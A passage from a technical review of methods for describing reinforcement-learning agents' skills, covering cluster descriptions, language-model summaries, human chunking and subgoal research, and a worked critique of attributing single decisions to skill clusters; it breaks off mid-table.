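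One of the two agents was an expert program with hand-written rules, so the researchers could compare the formulas with its rules. In one cluster, the best formulas described aircraft attacking the command center until it was destroyed, while the ground troops did nothing. The program had a matching rule to attack with aircraft alone once it had any. This match is stronger evidence than a label that merely looks right. However, the researchers had chosen the features partly with the program's rules in mind, so the search already had the terms it needed, which it wouldn't have for an agent whose strategy nobody knew.

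A formula can score high without being true of most runs. In another expert cluster, the top-ranked fact was that the command center was destroyed. This held in 40% of the cluster's runs, compared with 4% of the random ones, but the cluster's runs usually ended with the agent losing its whole army. Another formula listed for this cluster held in only 2% of its runs.

The destruction of the command center also ranked first in three of the expert's four clusters. The score makes this likely, because it compares every cluster with the same random agent and never with the other clusters. Invented figures for the grid room show the difference:

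| Statement | Share in the lava-crossing cluster | Share for a random agent | Share in the other clusters | Score against the random agent | Score against the other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out of the lava | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 1.14 | 0.01 |
| Passes through the gap | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 1.91 |

"Stays out of the lava" is the better description when the cluster is compared with a random agent, but it is true of almost everything a competent agent does. "Passes through the gap" is much better when the comparison is with the other clusters. A random agent is therefore a sensible comparison for describing a whole policy, but a cluster needs to be compared with its neighbours to be named. Sequeira and colleagues recognize a related problem, which is that clustering may not sort runs into groups that each have their own strategy. They had begun to search for short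 tactics across all the runs instead.

### Summaries written by a language model

A language model can describe a group of segments without a fixed list of predicates or formula shapes. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, which uses a language model to summarize an agent's whole policy from a written log of its runs. The same steps would work on the segments of a single cluster, though SySLLM does not name clusters.

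The first step is captioning. At each time step, one function describes what the agent observes ("The agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left") and another describes its action ("move forward"). Both functions followed hand-written rules in the experiments. The log contains these captions, the rewards, and which episode each step belongs to. It covered 50 episodes for each MiniGrid agent and five much longer ones for each agent in Crafter, the survival game.

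The log then goes into a prompt with general instructions, a description of the environment and the agent's task, and a request for a concise summary. In a 2025 draft of the same paper, Admoni and colleagues say they refined the prompt through repeated trials. Some of the summary's readability therefore comes from how the researchers selected the prompt, as with their choice of λ for the clusters.

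If the log is too long for the model, SySLLM splits it into parts, has the model summarize each part, and then has it summarize the summaries. It repeats this until everything fits.

Finally, SySLLM deals with the fact that a language model gives a different answer each time. It samples K candidate summaries T₁, …, T_K and uses a second model to turn each into a vector φ(T_i). It then computes the average vector c and each candidate's distance from it:

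d_i = ‖φ(T_i) − c‖

The system ranks the K candidate summaries by distance from the average and keeps the one whose rank is closest to K/2. With ten candidates, it would keep the fifth closest. Admoni and colleagues reason that summaries near the average capture broad regularities and those further away contain more specific detail, so one in the middle should offer some of both.

This selection filters out unusual summaries, which is useful if mistakes are rare and differ between samples. But it compares the candidates only with one another, not with the log. If most candidates share a mistake, the average shares it too, and the selection does not favor summaries without it.

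Some of the statements are close to the recorded data. According to its summary, the goal-directed agent in a key-and-door task finishes its episodes in about 15 to 25 steps, and the measured average was 20.25. Others add interpretation to the data. An agent that has to get past a strip of lava consistently avoids it, according to its summary, "demonstrating awareness of environmental hazards". The agent's success rate of 1.00 supports the claim that it avoids lava but is not evidence of awareness, since a fixed rule that turns away from orange squares would produce the same log.

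### Comparing the summaries with experts' own

Admoni and colleagues compared the summaries with ones written by six graduate students who had experience of reinforcement learning. Three of the students described each agent after watching a 120-second video, following the same guidelines as the language model. The researchers then split all the summaries into single claims and matched them by hand, scoring 1 for the same claim, 0.5 for a partial overlap and 0 for no match.

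Recall is the average score of the expert's claims, so it measures how much of what the expert noticed also appears in the generated summary. Precision is the average score of the generated claims. If an expert makes four claims and the generated summary matches two fully and one partly, recall is 2.5/4, or 0.625. Averaged over eight agents, recall was 0.840 and precision was 0.839.

All the experts rejected one claim about an agent that had to find its way past walls: "The agent frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The agent receives its field of view at each step and does not separately check for walls. A language model could easily infer such checking from a log that mentions walls at step after step.

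The figures show that the generated summaries resemble what a trained observer would write, but both could be wrong about the policy, because the experts were also interpreting behaviour, and from only two minutes of video. If an expert missed a real pattern that appears only in the other episodes, a summary that correctly described it would lose precision. If experts and language models both tend to see purpose in movement, their shared mistakes would raise the score. The experts also didn't fully agree with one another. For the goal-directed agent, the same generated summary had a recall of 0.500 against one expert and 0.917 against another.

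A precision score based on expert judgment does little to rule out vagueness, because an expert can accept a vague claim as long as it is true on some reading. The clearest example is the summary of an agent that chose its actions in Crafter uniformly at random. It includes the heading "Predictable Behavior" and describes consistent, ineffective patterns of action, although the agent's next action was as hard to predict as possible. The heading is defensible only if it means that every episode goes about equally badly, and the trained Crafter agent's summary has the same heading. Yet the random agent's summary had the highest precision of the eight, at 0.929.

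### Facts that never reach the log

The experts could see the screen, which gave them an advantage over the language model. The model had only the captions, which in MiniGrid list the visible objects and their positions relative to the agent. It would be hard to tell from such a log that an agent always heads for the same corner of the room.

The CoinRun agents that ran to the end of the level show how much an omission from the captions can matter. If a captioner had described their training runs and mentioned the coin but not the end wall, "goes for the coin" would have been the only account of the agents' goal available to the language model, however careful it was. The predicates in CAPS and the 51 features in StarCraft II impose the same limit. Those lists are at least short enough for a reader to inspect, whereas a reader can't tell from a fluent summary what information the language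 model lacked.

Longer captions would help, but they fill the prompt sooner, which makes it necessary to summarize in stages. If the summary of one part leaves out a rare behaviour, the final summary can't restore it. Summarizing in stages can also lose information about how often a behaviour occurs. If an agent gets stuck at a wall 40 times in one part of the log and once in another, but both partial summaries contain "sometimes gets stuck", the final summary can't recover the difference.

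The prompt can also give the model too much information. In one MiniGrid task, the agent must open a red door before a blue one, and the summary describes the agent as prioritizing the red door and "optimizing reward accumulation". The agent succeeded in 88% of its episodes, so the summary is probably right about the order. But a model could write the same sentence from the task description without seeing the log. A summary written that way would be a useful baseline, since only what the log adds to it is information about this particular agent.

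### Words before segments

All these methods put behaviour into words after an algorithm has collected it. In *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language*, Sharma, Torralba and Andreas (2021) instead used the words to help decide where one skill ends and the next begins. They worked with expert demonstrations in a simulated household. About 2,000 came with a list of instructions in ordinary English, such as "pick up the apple on the table", and about 19,000 had only a goal. None had marked boundaries between skills.

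The system has two main networks. A controller turns a goal into a list of descriptions, and an executor turns each description into actions and then a stop signal. Training repeats three steps:

1. With the descriptions fixed, it finds the boundaries that make the recorded actions most probable.
2. With the boundaries fixed, a third network proposes a description for each segment that lacks one.
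3. With both fixed, it trains the networks on the result.

The first step doesn't have to try every possible division. If best(i, j) is the highest probability of fitting the first j descriptions to the first i actions, then

best(i, j) = max over k < i of best(k, j − 1) × P(actions k + 1 to i | description j)

For each i and j, the program only has to choose where the latest segment began, because it has already found the best division of everything before that point. The executor is still untrained in the first round, so a simpler statistical model of the actions supplies the initial boundaries.

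The system predicted the exact sequence of actions for 56% of subtasks when only a tenth of the demonstrations had instructions, and for 58% when all of them did. Leaving out the demonstrations without instructions reduced the figure to 52%, while supplying the correct boundaries raised it to 65%. In this setting, finding the boundaries was a bigger problem than the shortage of instructions.

Unlike the labels in Rishav and colleagues' table, these descriptions are an input to the executor when it selects actions, so changing the words can change its behaviour. This is true only of the new agent, not of the expert that produced the demonstrations.

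The descriptions can also contain details that nobody observed. The network that proposes them receives the actions in the segment, the actions in the next segment and the overall goal. The researchers left out the images because adding them didn't make the network more accurate. If it writes that an apple was "on the counter", the location must come from the actions and the goal or from what is usual in kitchens. The controller also relies on familiar phrasing when the goal is strange. Given the goal of cleaning a bowl and then slicing it, it produced a sensible-looking list that ended with slicing the bowl and putting the knife down in it.

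Newer systems use large pretrained models for more of this work. In *Learning Semantic Atomic Skills for Multi-Task Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a model that handles both images and text describes each segment of a robot demonstration. For the instruction "put rubbish in bin", it produces "grasp the rubbish" and "place the rubbish in the bin", which become the labels "grasp" and "place". The model also receives the instruction as input, which would still bias it toward "grasp" if the robot pushed the rubbish along the table instead.

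*Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) applies the idea to agents that type commands into a computer. A language model cuts each run into pairs of a situation and a skill, such as a project with failing tests and the workflow that runs them. It describes each in fewer than 15 words, and a program then clusters the descriptions. As in CODEX, the clusters therefore depend on the wording. Two different procedures could land in the same cluster if both are described as "Install missing package", and a single procedure could be split between clusters if it is phrased in two ways.

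### Names drawn from a few examples

A single segment contains many incidental details, and a language model can't tell from one example which of them matter. In *Skill Set Optimization*, Nottingham, Majumder and colleagues (2024) therefore derive each skill from two similar segments, each two to five actions long, from different runs of a language-model agent. They give higher scores to pairs with similar states and actions, then to those that led to high rewards, and then to longer ones. They then search for high-scoring pairs that don't overlap.

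The model receives the two segments in a prompt and must summarize them, describe their similarities and name the skill. It must also write numbered instructions and give an observation that would show success. For one pair from NetHack, a dungeon game, the instructions were to stand next to the door, apply the key and confirm, and the observation was "You succeed in unlocking the door".

Comparing two segments removes details that appear in only one of them, such as the color of a door, but not incidental details that they share. If both grid-room examples approach the gap from the left, "from the left" may well become part of the skill. The model can also add material. In a text-based science game, the recorded segments averaged 2.64 actions and the generated instructions averaged 3.18 steps. In NetHack, the averages were 2.95 and 3.27. Some of the extra steps may just divide one action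 into two.

Nottingham and colleagues also had the agent report which skill it was carrying out at each step. These reports were correct about 70% of the time on the three subgoals they checked, even though the agent had been given the descriptions.

Whether a text describes an agent depends on what the prompt asks for. One prompt in *SkillRL* (2026) presents failed runs and asks for new skills that would help avoid the failures, each with a title of three to five words. These titles name things the agent should have done, so anyone who read them as a list of its abilities would credit it with skills it lacked. *Skill-Pro* (2026) contains a prompt much closer to description, which asks for a summary of observable events only and forbids advice and explanations of success or failure. That prompt served as a comparison in an experiment, though. The system's main prompt asks for improved skills,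 written as a starting condition, a list of steps and a stopping condition, which correspond to the three parts of an option.

Most of these prompts show the model one group of examples without the other groups it needs to distinguish it from. A model shown only the lava-crossing cluster could reasonably answer "Moves towards the goal", but that description would fit half the other clusters equally well. SkillRL's prompt includes the titles of existing skills, which helps to prevent exact duplicates. But titles without examples don't show the model where one skill stops and another begins.

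*LifeMem* (2026), a system that stores a language-model agent's experience for later use, has the model compare each new run with the existing clusters. The model can add the run to a cluster or create a new one, but it is prompted to prefer broadening an existing cluster. This keeps the collection small, but a cluster keeps its name as its contents grow, so a name that fitted the first few runs may become too narrow for later ones. This could also lead the model to choose vague names from the start. To explain an agent, it would be better to show the model segments from the most similar clusters and ask it what the target cluster has that they lack. For the lava-crossing cluster, this would rule out "moves towards the goal" as an answer but allow "passes through the gap".

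## How people form skills, and how well they can describe them

A researcher who labels a cluster "passes through the gap" treats several steps as one unit. People seem to act in such units too. *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions* (McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a new cook who first needs separate instructions to melt the butter and stir in the flour, and later only needs to hear "make a roux". Psychologists infer these units from pauses, mistakes and what people carry over to a new task, and they can also ask people what they are doing.

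### Chunks in chess

A chunk is a group of items that a person stores and recalls as one. The classic evidence comes from *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), which tested a master, a weaker but experienced player, and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the second player about eight, and the beginner about four. When the pieces were placed randomly, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master was therefore better at remembering arrangements that occur in games, rather than at remembering in general.

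Chase and Simon looked for the chunks by timing the pauses between placements as the players rebuilt the board. They proposed that a pause of more than two seconds marks the start of a new chunk. If a player put down a king, a rook and three pawns in quick succession, paused for four seconds and then added two knights, this rule would give a chunk of five pieces and a chunk of two.

Chase and Simon checked in several ways whether the two-second boundary was arbitrary. One check was whether pieces placed one after another were related in any of five ways, such as one defending the other or the two standing side by side. By chance, about 32% of pairs would have none of these relations. Only 3% of pairs placed within two seconds had none, compared with 26% of pairs placed with a longer gap. In a second task, the players copied a board that stayed in view, and Chase and Simon treated the pieces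 placed after one glance as a chunk. The pattern of relations within these chunks closely matched the pattern for pieces placed within two seconds in the first task, with a correlation of 0.89. Moving the boundary to two and a half seconds would have made no important difference to the results.

The evidence that players group pieces into chunks is much firmer than any count of the chunks. Chase and Simon expected all three players to recall about the same number, with larger chunks for the master. The master's first chunk did average 3.8 pieces on middle-game positions, compared with 2.6 and 2.4 for the others. But the master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 on average compared with 5.7 and 5.3, perhaps because some of them were good guesses based on general knowledge of chess. *Chunks in expert memory*, a later test that used both a physical board and a computer display, reports no more than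 three chunks in most cases.

Most of the master's chunks were easy to name. Of the 77, 60 fell into three familiar types: pawn chains, castled kings, and clusters of pieces of one color. The researchers chose these names rather than taking them from the master's own account. Chase and Simon thought the process was too fast for a player to describe accurately, and "probably unavailable to conscious introspection".

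### Chunks and practice

Chunks may also explain why people keep getting faster at a task long after they can do it without mistakes. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, start from the power law of practice:

T = B N^(−a)

T is the time the task takes on the Nth attempt, B is the time on the first attempt, and a sets the rate of improvement. If a is 0.5, the time halves between the first attempt and the fourth, but it does not halve again until the sixteenth.

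Their test case was a task with ten lights and ten buttons, in which a person presses the buttons that match the lit lights. The lights can form 1,023 patterns, not counting the one with no lights on. In an earlier experiment, response times followed a power law over more than 75,000 trials.

Rosenbloom and Newell propose that a person starts by handling each light separately and gradually merges patterns that occur together into larger units, called chunks. If all the patterns are equally common, two particular lights are both on in about a quarter of the trials, so a chunk for that pair is useful almost immediately. A chunk for a pattern covering all ten lights is useful only once in 1,023 trials on average. Improvement therefore slows as the chunks left to learn become larger and rarer.

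In their computer model, a trial took 13 processing cycles plus 31 for each pattern used, so the same trial would take 168 cycles with five separate patterns and 44 with one large chunk. The simulated times followed a power law over 72,633 trials, but the full model was so slow that they ran it for only nine trials with one hand and estimated the rest with a simpler version. They also set the chance of forming a chunk to 1% at each opportunity, because the model otherwise learned much too quickly.

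The simulation shows that chunking can produce the practice curve, but the curve is weak evidence that chunking is the cause, because people also get faster when they find a better strategy. It is also weak evidence about which chunks a person has formed. The pauses in the chess experiments are more informative because they indicate where one chunk ends and the next begins.

### Dividing a task into subgoals

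Crossing the lava is more like one leg of a journey, with a subgoal at its end, than like a chess position. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) studied how people choose such subgoals. Forty people learned the layout of an imaginary town with ten locations, split into two halves joined by a single link. They never saw a map and only practised naming the three neighbours of each location. They then chose a site for a bus stop that they could reach from anywhere. After an adjustment for chance, the two locations at the ends of the link were the first choice 4.4 times as often as the others.

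The link is a sensible place for a bus stop, so this result does not prove that people plan routes in halves. Another of their experiments used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. Some of the problems have two solutions of equal length. The arrangements of disks fall into three regions, one for each peg the largest disk can be on. One solution crosses one boundary between regions, and the other crosses two. Of 35 people, 17 mostly chose the solution with one crossing and seven mostly chose the other.

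One reason people may divide a task into parts is that planning then takes less time and memory. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov et al., 2020) describes a planner that groups neighbouring places, finds a route from group to group, and works out individual moves only within the current group. Without groups, a planner may need about a billion units of time and memory for a billion places. If N places are arranged in L levels of groups within groups, the planner needs roughly N^(1/L) + L units, which is 10 + 9 = 19 for a billion places in nine levels.

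The planner considers only one link between any two groups, so it can miss a shortcut that uses another. Tomov and colleagues tested whether people make the same kind of mistake. They used a ring of subway stations, numbered here from 1 to 10, in which no station is a natural bottleneck. The 80 practice trips included many from 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 and from 10 to 7, as well as trips between random stations. This practice should lead people to form three groups of stations: 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 10.

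The test was a new trip from station 6 to station 1. Both ways around the ring take five moves, but the route through station 5 crosses one boundary between groups and the route through station 7 crosses two. Of 87 people, 58 set off towards station 5. The researchers then removed station 10, which made the route through station 7 one move shorter. After similar practice, 53 of 78 people still set off the longer way, a significantly larger share than among people who had practised only random trips.

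Tomov and colleagues ran a third experiment, with 127 people, to test whether frequent practice had simply linked stations 5 and 6 in people's minds. They changed the practice trips so that the expected groups would lead people to choose station 7, although station 6 appeared equally often with stations 5 and 7. By the last test of that stage, 75 people chose station 7. The preference reversed when the practice trips changed again. People were also slower to move between groups than to make equally practised moves within one. Both their choices and their timing thus reflect the groups, although the effects are modest and many people chose the other route.

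Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, make the trade-off explicit. In their model, each leg of a journey has the value

value = −(number of moves) − (time spent planning)

and the best set of subgoals gives the highest total value, averaged over the trips a person may have to make. The time spent planning depends on the search method.

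For example, suppose there are three possible moves from each location, and it takes one unit of effort to make a move or to check one possible sequence of moves. The table compares planning a six-move trip all at once with planning it in two halves.

| Plan | Moves | Sequences to check | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 6 | 3⁶ = 729 | −735 |
| Through a subgoal on the way | 6 | 2 × 3³ = 54 | −60 |
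| Through a subgoal that adds two moves | 8 | 2 × 3⁴ = 162 | −170 |

The subgoal on the way is best, but even the subgoal that requires a detour is better than planning the whole trip at once. If checking a sequence counted as only a thousandth of a move, the detour would be the worst of the three options. Subgoals that make a person's route longer could therefore still be a good compromise if they save enough planning.

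Earlier theories make largely the same predictions for towns with an obvious bottleneck, so Correa and colleagues drew 30 layouts of eight locations at random from a set of 1,676. Each of 806 people learned one layout. The screen showed the locations in a circle, in random order, with only the links from the current location visible. Participants made 30 longer trips, mixed with short ones to even out how often they visited each location. The researchers then asked them about ten trips, and they chose a subgoal for each.

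Among the models derived from a general principle, the one based on planning costs predicted the answers best. Its search method looks one move ahead, then two, and so on. A simpler measure, betweenness centrality, predicted the answers even better. It measures how often a location lies on the shortest routes between other locations. In the seven-by-seven grid room, the gap in the lava has very high betweenness. Leaving out the gap itself, there are 861 pairs of safe squares, and 441 of them have one square on each side of the lava, so the gap lies on the shortest route for 51% of pairs.

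Betweenness is only part of the explanation. All the stations in Tomov and colleagues' ring have the same betweenness if every trip is equally likely, yet people grouped them according to the trips they had practised. To predict an agent's skills from the human results, an analyst would need to know which tasks the agent had trained on, as well as the layout of the room.

### What people can say about a skill

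Correa and colleagues relied heavily on what people said about their subgoals, so they compared these answers with the routes the same people had taken earlier. On trips with several equally short routes, people's routes passed through the subgoal they later named 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% for random choices among the shortest routes. The difference is statistically reliable but small. People gave their answers minutes after the trips, when they may have known the layout better, which probably weakened the match. Even so, one can infer little about the route a person took on a particular trip from the subgoal they named.

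The gap between what people can do and what they can describe is larger in experiments where they learn to control a simulated system. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found that practice made people better at controlling the system but no better at answering questions about it. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Instruction did improve control when people also talked through the task as they worked, but talking without instruction improved neither control nor answers.

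One of these systems was a sugar factory that follows the rule

Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁

where Pₜ is the current output in thousands of tons, Pₜ₋₁ is the previous output, and Wₜ is the number of workers in hundreds. Both output and workforce must stay between 1 and 12, and the output is often one unit higher or lower than the rule predicts. The goal is an output of 9.

Suppose the last output was 6. Without the random changes, hiring 900 workers gives 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, and hiring 900 again gives 2 × 9 − 12 = 6. The output then alternates between 6 and 12 while the workforce stays at 900. A better method is to hire a number halfway between the last output and the target. In this case, hiring 700 or 800 workers gives an output of 8 or 10, and the researchers counted both as hits. People do not find this method easily, even though it fits in one sentence. In *Negative Correlations between Control Performance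 and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995), 38 students did the task, and even the best hit the target on only 16 of the first 30 trials.

In one of the 1984 experiments, people who controlled the factory better were worse at answering questions about it. Some psychologists took this as a sign of two separate kinds of learning, only one of which people can report. Buchner and colleagues, who include one of the original experimenters, offer a simpler explanation. The factory has 12 possible outputs and 12 possible workforce sizes, which makes 144 situations. A good controller stays near the target and so keeps meeting the same few situations, while a poor one meets many more. Because the questions are drawn from the whole range, the poor controller has seen more of the answers.

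Their two experiments supported both steps of this argument, but only under certain conditions. Students who controlled the factory better encountered fewer different situations, and students who had encountered more situations answered more questions correctly. A person may know exactly what to do at an output of 8, 9 or 10 but be unable to say what would happen at 2 because they lack experience at that level, which is different from having knowledge they cannot put into words.

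The same problem affects descriptions of artificial agents. A well-trained agent in the grid room may visit only a few squares on its way to the gap, so a description based on its recordings could be accurate for those squares but a poor guide to what the agent does in a far corner. The description would then score low on a test with states drawn evenly from the whole room and high on a test with states from ordinary runs. Both scores would be valid, since the tests measure accuracy over different sets of states.

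### Names that two people develop together

People can still become very good at describing procedures to each other. McCarthy and colleagues paired up 98 people to build block towers on a screen. One person, the architect, saw a picture of two towers and sent written instructions. The other, the builder, placed the blocks without seeing the picture and could not write back. There were three different towers of four blocks each, and each pair of towers appeared four times, making 12 rounds.

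The builders were accurate from the start, with about one block out of place, and they improved even as the instructions became shorter. Architects used words such as "block" and "horizontal" less often and "shape" and "C" more often. They had begun to name whole towers instead of describing where each block went.

McCarthy and colleagues explain the change with a model of two processes. First, both people learn reusable procedures. A new procedure is worth storing if it shortens the description of the towers seen so far by enough to justify a larger stock of procedures. This resembles the description-length objective that Fu and colleagues used to find skills in recorded actions. Second, the architect weighs the length of an instruction against the risk of misunderstanding:

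U = (1 − β) × Σ ln p − β × length

Here p is the probability that the builder understands one step correctly, the sum runs over all the steps, and β is the weight on brevity. The value of β that best matched people's behaviour was 0.3. At that value, ignoring sideways movements, eight single-block instructions that the builder is certain to understand score −0.3 × 8 = −2.4. Two tower names that each have a 20% chance of being understood score about −2.9, so the architect should describe the individual blocks. At a 50% chance, the names score about −1.6 and are the better choice.

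The model always learned parts of towers, such as a corner that two towers shared, before it learned whole towers, but people rarely named these parts. They may not have noticed them, or they may have seen no reason to mention them. An algorithm that looks for repeated sequences, such as Sequitur, can therefore find units that people have no ready name for.

Practice made names clearer within each pair, but the wording also became more different between pairs. A builder who has already made the tower called "C" can understand the name, but a newcomer might need to see the tower first. Like the newcomer, a reader of skill labels lacks the shared experience that would settle what "Exploration Variety" means. Showing a few segments next to each label would supply some of that experience.

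### What carries over to an artificial agent

The human findings make it reasonable to look for reusable units in an agent, but an agent can behave like people without setting subgoals. In *Learning to Decompose*, Li and McClelland (2025) trained neural networks to produce shortest routes, partly on the 30 layouts from Correa and colleagues' experiment. When several routes between two locations were equally short, each appeared equally often in the training data. On trips outside the training data, the networks still favored routes through locations with high betweenness, as people do. The effect was small but consistent, and it did not appear in networks trained on random walks.

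One type of network could fill in the locations of a route in any order, so Li and McClelland could see which location it filled in first. If that first location counts as the network's subgoal, its subgoals did not match people's. The network tended to fill in locations with high betweenness midway through the process. Another type produced routes one location at a time. Probes could decode the final goal from its internal activity, but only limited information about the locations further along the route.

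A preference for routes through the gap is therefore not enough to show that an agent treats the gap as a subgoal. Experience with efficient routes might also produce some of people's preferences without any deliberate choice of subgoals. In the networks, the preference was strongest early in training and then weakened. Li and McClelland suggest looking for the same pattern in people.

The case that people's skills are made up of units is stronger because it draws on several kinds of evidence. Each kind may have a counterpart in an agent, but any of these counterparts could be misleading.

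| Evidence in people | Counterpart in an agent | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: pauses between chess chunks, slower moves between groups of stations | A sharp change in internal activity where one skill should end | The view changes sharply at the same point |
| Errors: a longer route after practice that grouped the stations | A longer route after training on tasks that group the squares | The agent learned a fixed response to certain squares |
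| Transfer: old groups shape a new trip | Faster learning of a new task that contains the old skill | The tasks share something else, such as their rewards |

Timing usually doesn't help, because a standard policy network does the same amount of computation for every action. Errors and transfer are more promising. An experimenter could train two agents in the same room on different sets of trips, then give both the same new trip. If each agent chose according to the groups its own training should have produced, the room's layout could not explain the difference between their choices. As in the third subway experiment, the training trips would also have to be designed to rule out simple links between neighbouring squares as an explanation.

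When the chess players copied random boards in plain view, all three still tended to place related pieces together, such as adjacent pieces of the same color, so such grouping is not in itself a sign of skill. The more skilled players took in each group faster and remembered more of real positions. As another control, an analyst could run the clustering algorithm on recordings of an untrained agent. If those clusters were as tidy as the trained agent's, tidiness would not be evidence that the trained agent had learned any units. A second task in the chess study also gave much the same chunks, whereas the clusters that Rishav and colleagues found in the lava room come from a single procedure.

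A more specific test uses the fact that an option keeps running until it ends. Suppose an agent is halfway down through the gap when the experimenter moves the goal to the upper part of the room. The experimenter also starts a second run from the same square, with the goal already in its new place. If the agent keeps going down in the first run but goes up in the second, its choice depends on what it was already doing as well as on the current state. If this difference appears during crossings but not after them, it is good evidence that the agent carries out the crossing as a unit.

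An agent without memory cannot pass this test, because its action probabilities depend only on the current state. It cannot run a skill the way an agent runs an option, so it cannot literally switch to a lava-crossing skill. It could still reuse one internal computation in many crossings, but this test would not detect that.

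## Assigning a single decision to a named skill

An analyst can ask which cluster of recorded behaviour an agent's action most resembles, even if the agent has no memory and so can't switch to a lava-crossing skill. Rishav and colleagues train a separate model to imitate each cluster, then assign the action to the cluster whose model acts most like the agent. Once that cluster has a label, the result reads like an explanation, such as "The agent moved down because it was crossing lava."

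### The closest imitation

Rishav and colleagues train the agent, a policy π, on all the recorded trajectories. For each cluster k, they also train a behaviour cloning model M_k on that cluster's segments alone. M_k learns to predict the recorded action from the state. To explain a decision, they give the same state to the policy and to every M_k, and compare the outputs.

For the running robot HalfCheetah, an action is a list of d numbers that set the forces at its joints. The comparison uses the mean squared error:

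MSE(a, â_k) = (1/d) Σ (a_i − â_k,i)²

Here a is the policy's action and â_k is the action that M_k predicts. The method assigns the decision to the cluster with the smallest error. With two joints, suppose the policy's action is (0.5, −0.2), the "leaping" model predicts (0.4, −0.1) and the "bounding" model predicts (0.5, 0.2). The errors are 0.01 and 0.08, so the explanation is "leaping", even though the bounding model predicts the first joint's value exactly.

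In the grid room and in Seaquest, the agent chooses from a short list of actions, so the comparison uses probabilities. If the agent gives action j the probability p_a,j and M_k gives it p_k,j, the cross-entropy is

L_CE(p_a, p_k) = − Σ p_a,j ln p_k,j

This number is large when M_k gives a low probability to actions the agent favours. The decision is again assigned to the cluster with the smallest value.

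In the draft, Rishav and colleagues report that attribution had high accuracy, but they give no figure. They show examples, such as a leaping robot whose action was attributed to a leaping cluster. The pictures include several earlier frames for context, although the attribution concerns only the last frame. A reader may therefore find a label convincing because of movement that wasn't used in the attribution.

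For the published version, Rishav and colleagues compared their method with ones that attribute decisions to whole trajectories. They report better fidelity, more coherent clusters and higher ratings from people. Fidelity in this field usually means how closely the model behind an explanation reproduces the agent's output. The result supports the move to smaller units, but a high fidelity score would not show that the clusters are meaningful. If the recorded steps were split into 12 groups at random, each group would be a fair sample of the data, so each of the 12 models could imitate the policy quite well, and the closest of them would do better still. Random groups would therefore be a useful comparison for any score of this kind.

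### Winning by 0.0007

Suppose the agent is in the top row of the grid room, where a wall rules out moving up. Its probabilities for down, right and left are (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). The model for "crossing lava" gives (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) and the model for "exploring" gives (0.65, 0.25, 0.10). The cross-entropies are

Crossing lava: −(0.60 ln 0.55 + 0.30 ln 0.35 + 0.10 ln 0.10) ≈ 0.9039

Exploring: −(0.60 ln 0.65 + 0.30 ln 0.25 + 0.10 ln 0.10) ≈ 0.9046

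The explanation names only "crossing lava", so a reader can't tell how close the result was. The agent would have to choose a move from this square about 4,200 times, on average, before the evidence favoured the lava model by 20 to 1. A tiny error in the lava model would also reverse the result. If the model gave (0.54, 0.36, 0.10) instead, its cross-entropy would be 0.9065 and the method would choose "exploring". Training the same network twice from different random starting points could easily produce a difference of that size.

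The skill assigned to a decision also depends on whether the analyst uses the agent's probabilities for all actions or only the action it took. The draft's formula uses the full probabilities, but its account of the experiments refers to observed actions.

| Comparison | Crossing lava | Exploring | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with the agent's probabilities | 0.9039 | 0.9046 | Crossing lava |
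| Cross-entropy with the move it made | 0.598 | 0.431 | Exploring |
| Mean squared difference in probabilities | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | Tie |

An explanation should therefore report the margin between the best two skills. Cross-entropies make this margin hard to judge because each includes the agent's own uncertainty. Even a perfect imitation would score 0.8979 here, the entropy of the agent's probabilities, −Σ p_a,j ln p_a,j. Subtracting it leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero for a perfect imitation. The divergence is 0.0060 for "crossing lava" and 0.0067 for "exploring". Both models fit well, so the explanation should name both skills and add that their scores are too close to choose between them.

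The closest model can also fit badly. Suppose the agent's probabilities for down, right and left are (0.02, 0.03, 0.95), while the two models stay the same. The divergences are now 2.00 and 2.01. "Crossing lava" is still the closest, although its model gives a probability of only 0.10 to a move that the agent makes 95% of the time. The method therefore needs a "no skill fits" result for decisions where even the smallest divergence is above some limit. To set that limit, an analyst could hold back some of each cluster's segments from training and measure the policy's divergence from the cluster's own model on those steps. A reasonable starting limit would be the divergence that 95% of those steps stay within.

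A small divergence can still mislead, because the comparison doesn't check whether the current state resembles the states in the cluster. The lava model learned from squares around the gap, where most moves are down, and it may well predict "down" in a far corner too. A step down in that corner could then be labelled as crossing lava. There are also only four moves to distinguish 12 clusters, so in any state at least three of the models must share the same most likely move.

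An analyst can check attribution simply by running it on the recorded steps. Each step already belongs to a cluster through its code, so the analyst can count how often attribution returns the same cluster. Disagreements would be informative because the codes reflect the steps leading up to an action, while the attribution formulas use only the current state.

### Typical of a skill or caused by it

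The comparison can't establish the origins of a decision, including where the policy learned it, although Rishav and colleagues present attribution as insight into these "origins." A close match shows that an action is typical of a cluster. Whether the agent learned the action from the cluster's segments depends on what it would do if it had trained without them.

The cluster that most resembles a decision can differ from the one that most influenced it. For example, suppose a very simple learner copies, for each square, how often each move appears in its training data. The data contain 1,010 moves from one square, divided among three clusters. Each set of three numbers gives the shares of moves down, right and left, in that order.

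| Cluster | Moves from this square | Shares in the cluster | Divergence from the agent | Agent's probabilities without the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing lava | 10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Following walls | 500 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 |
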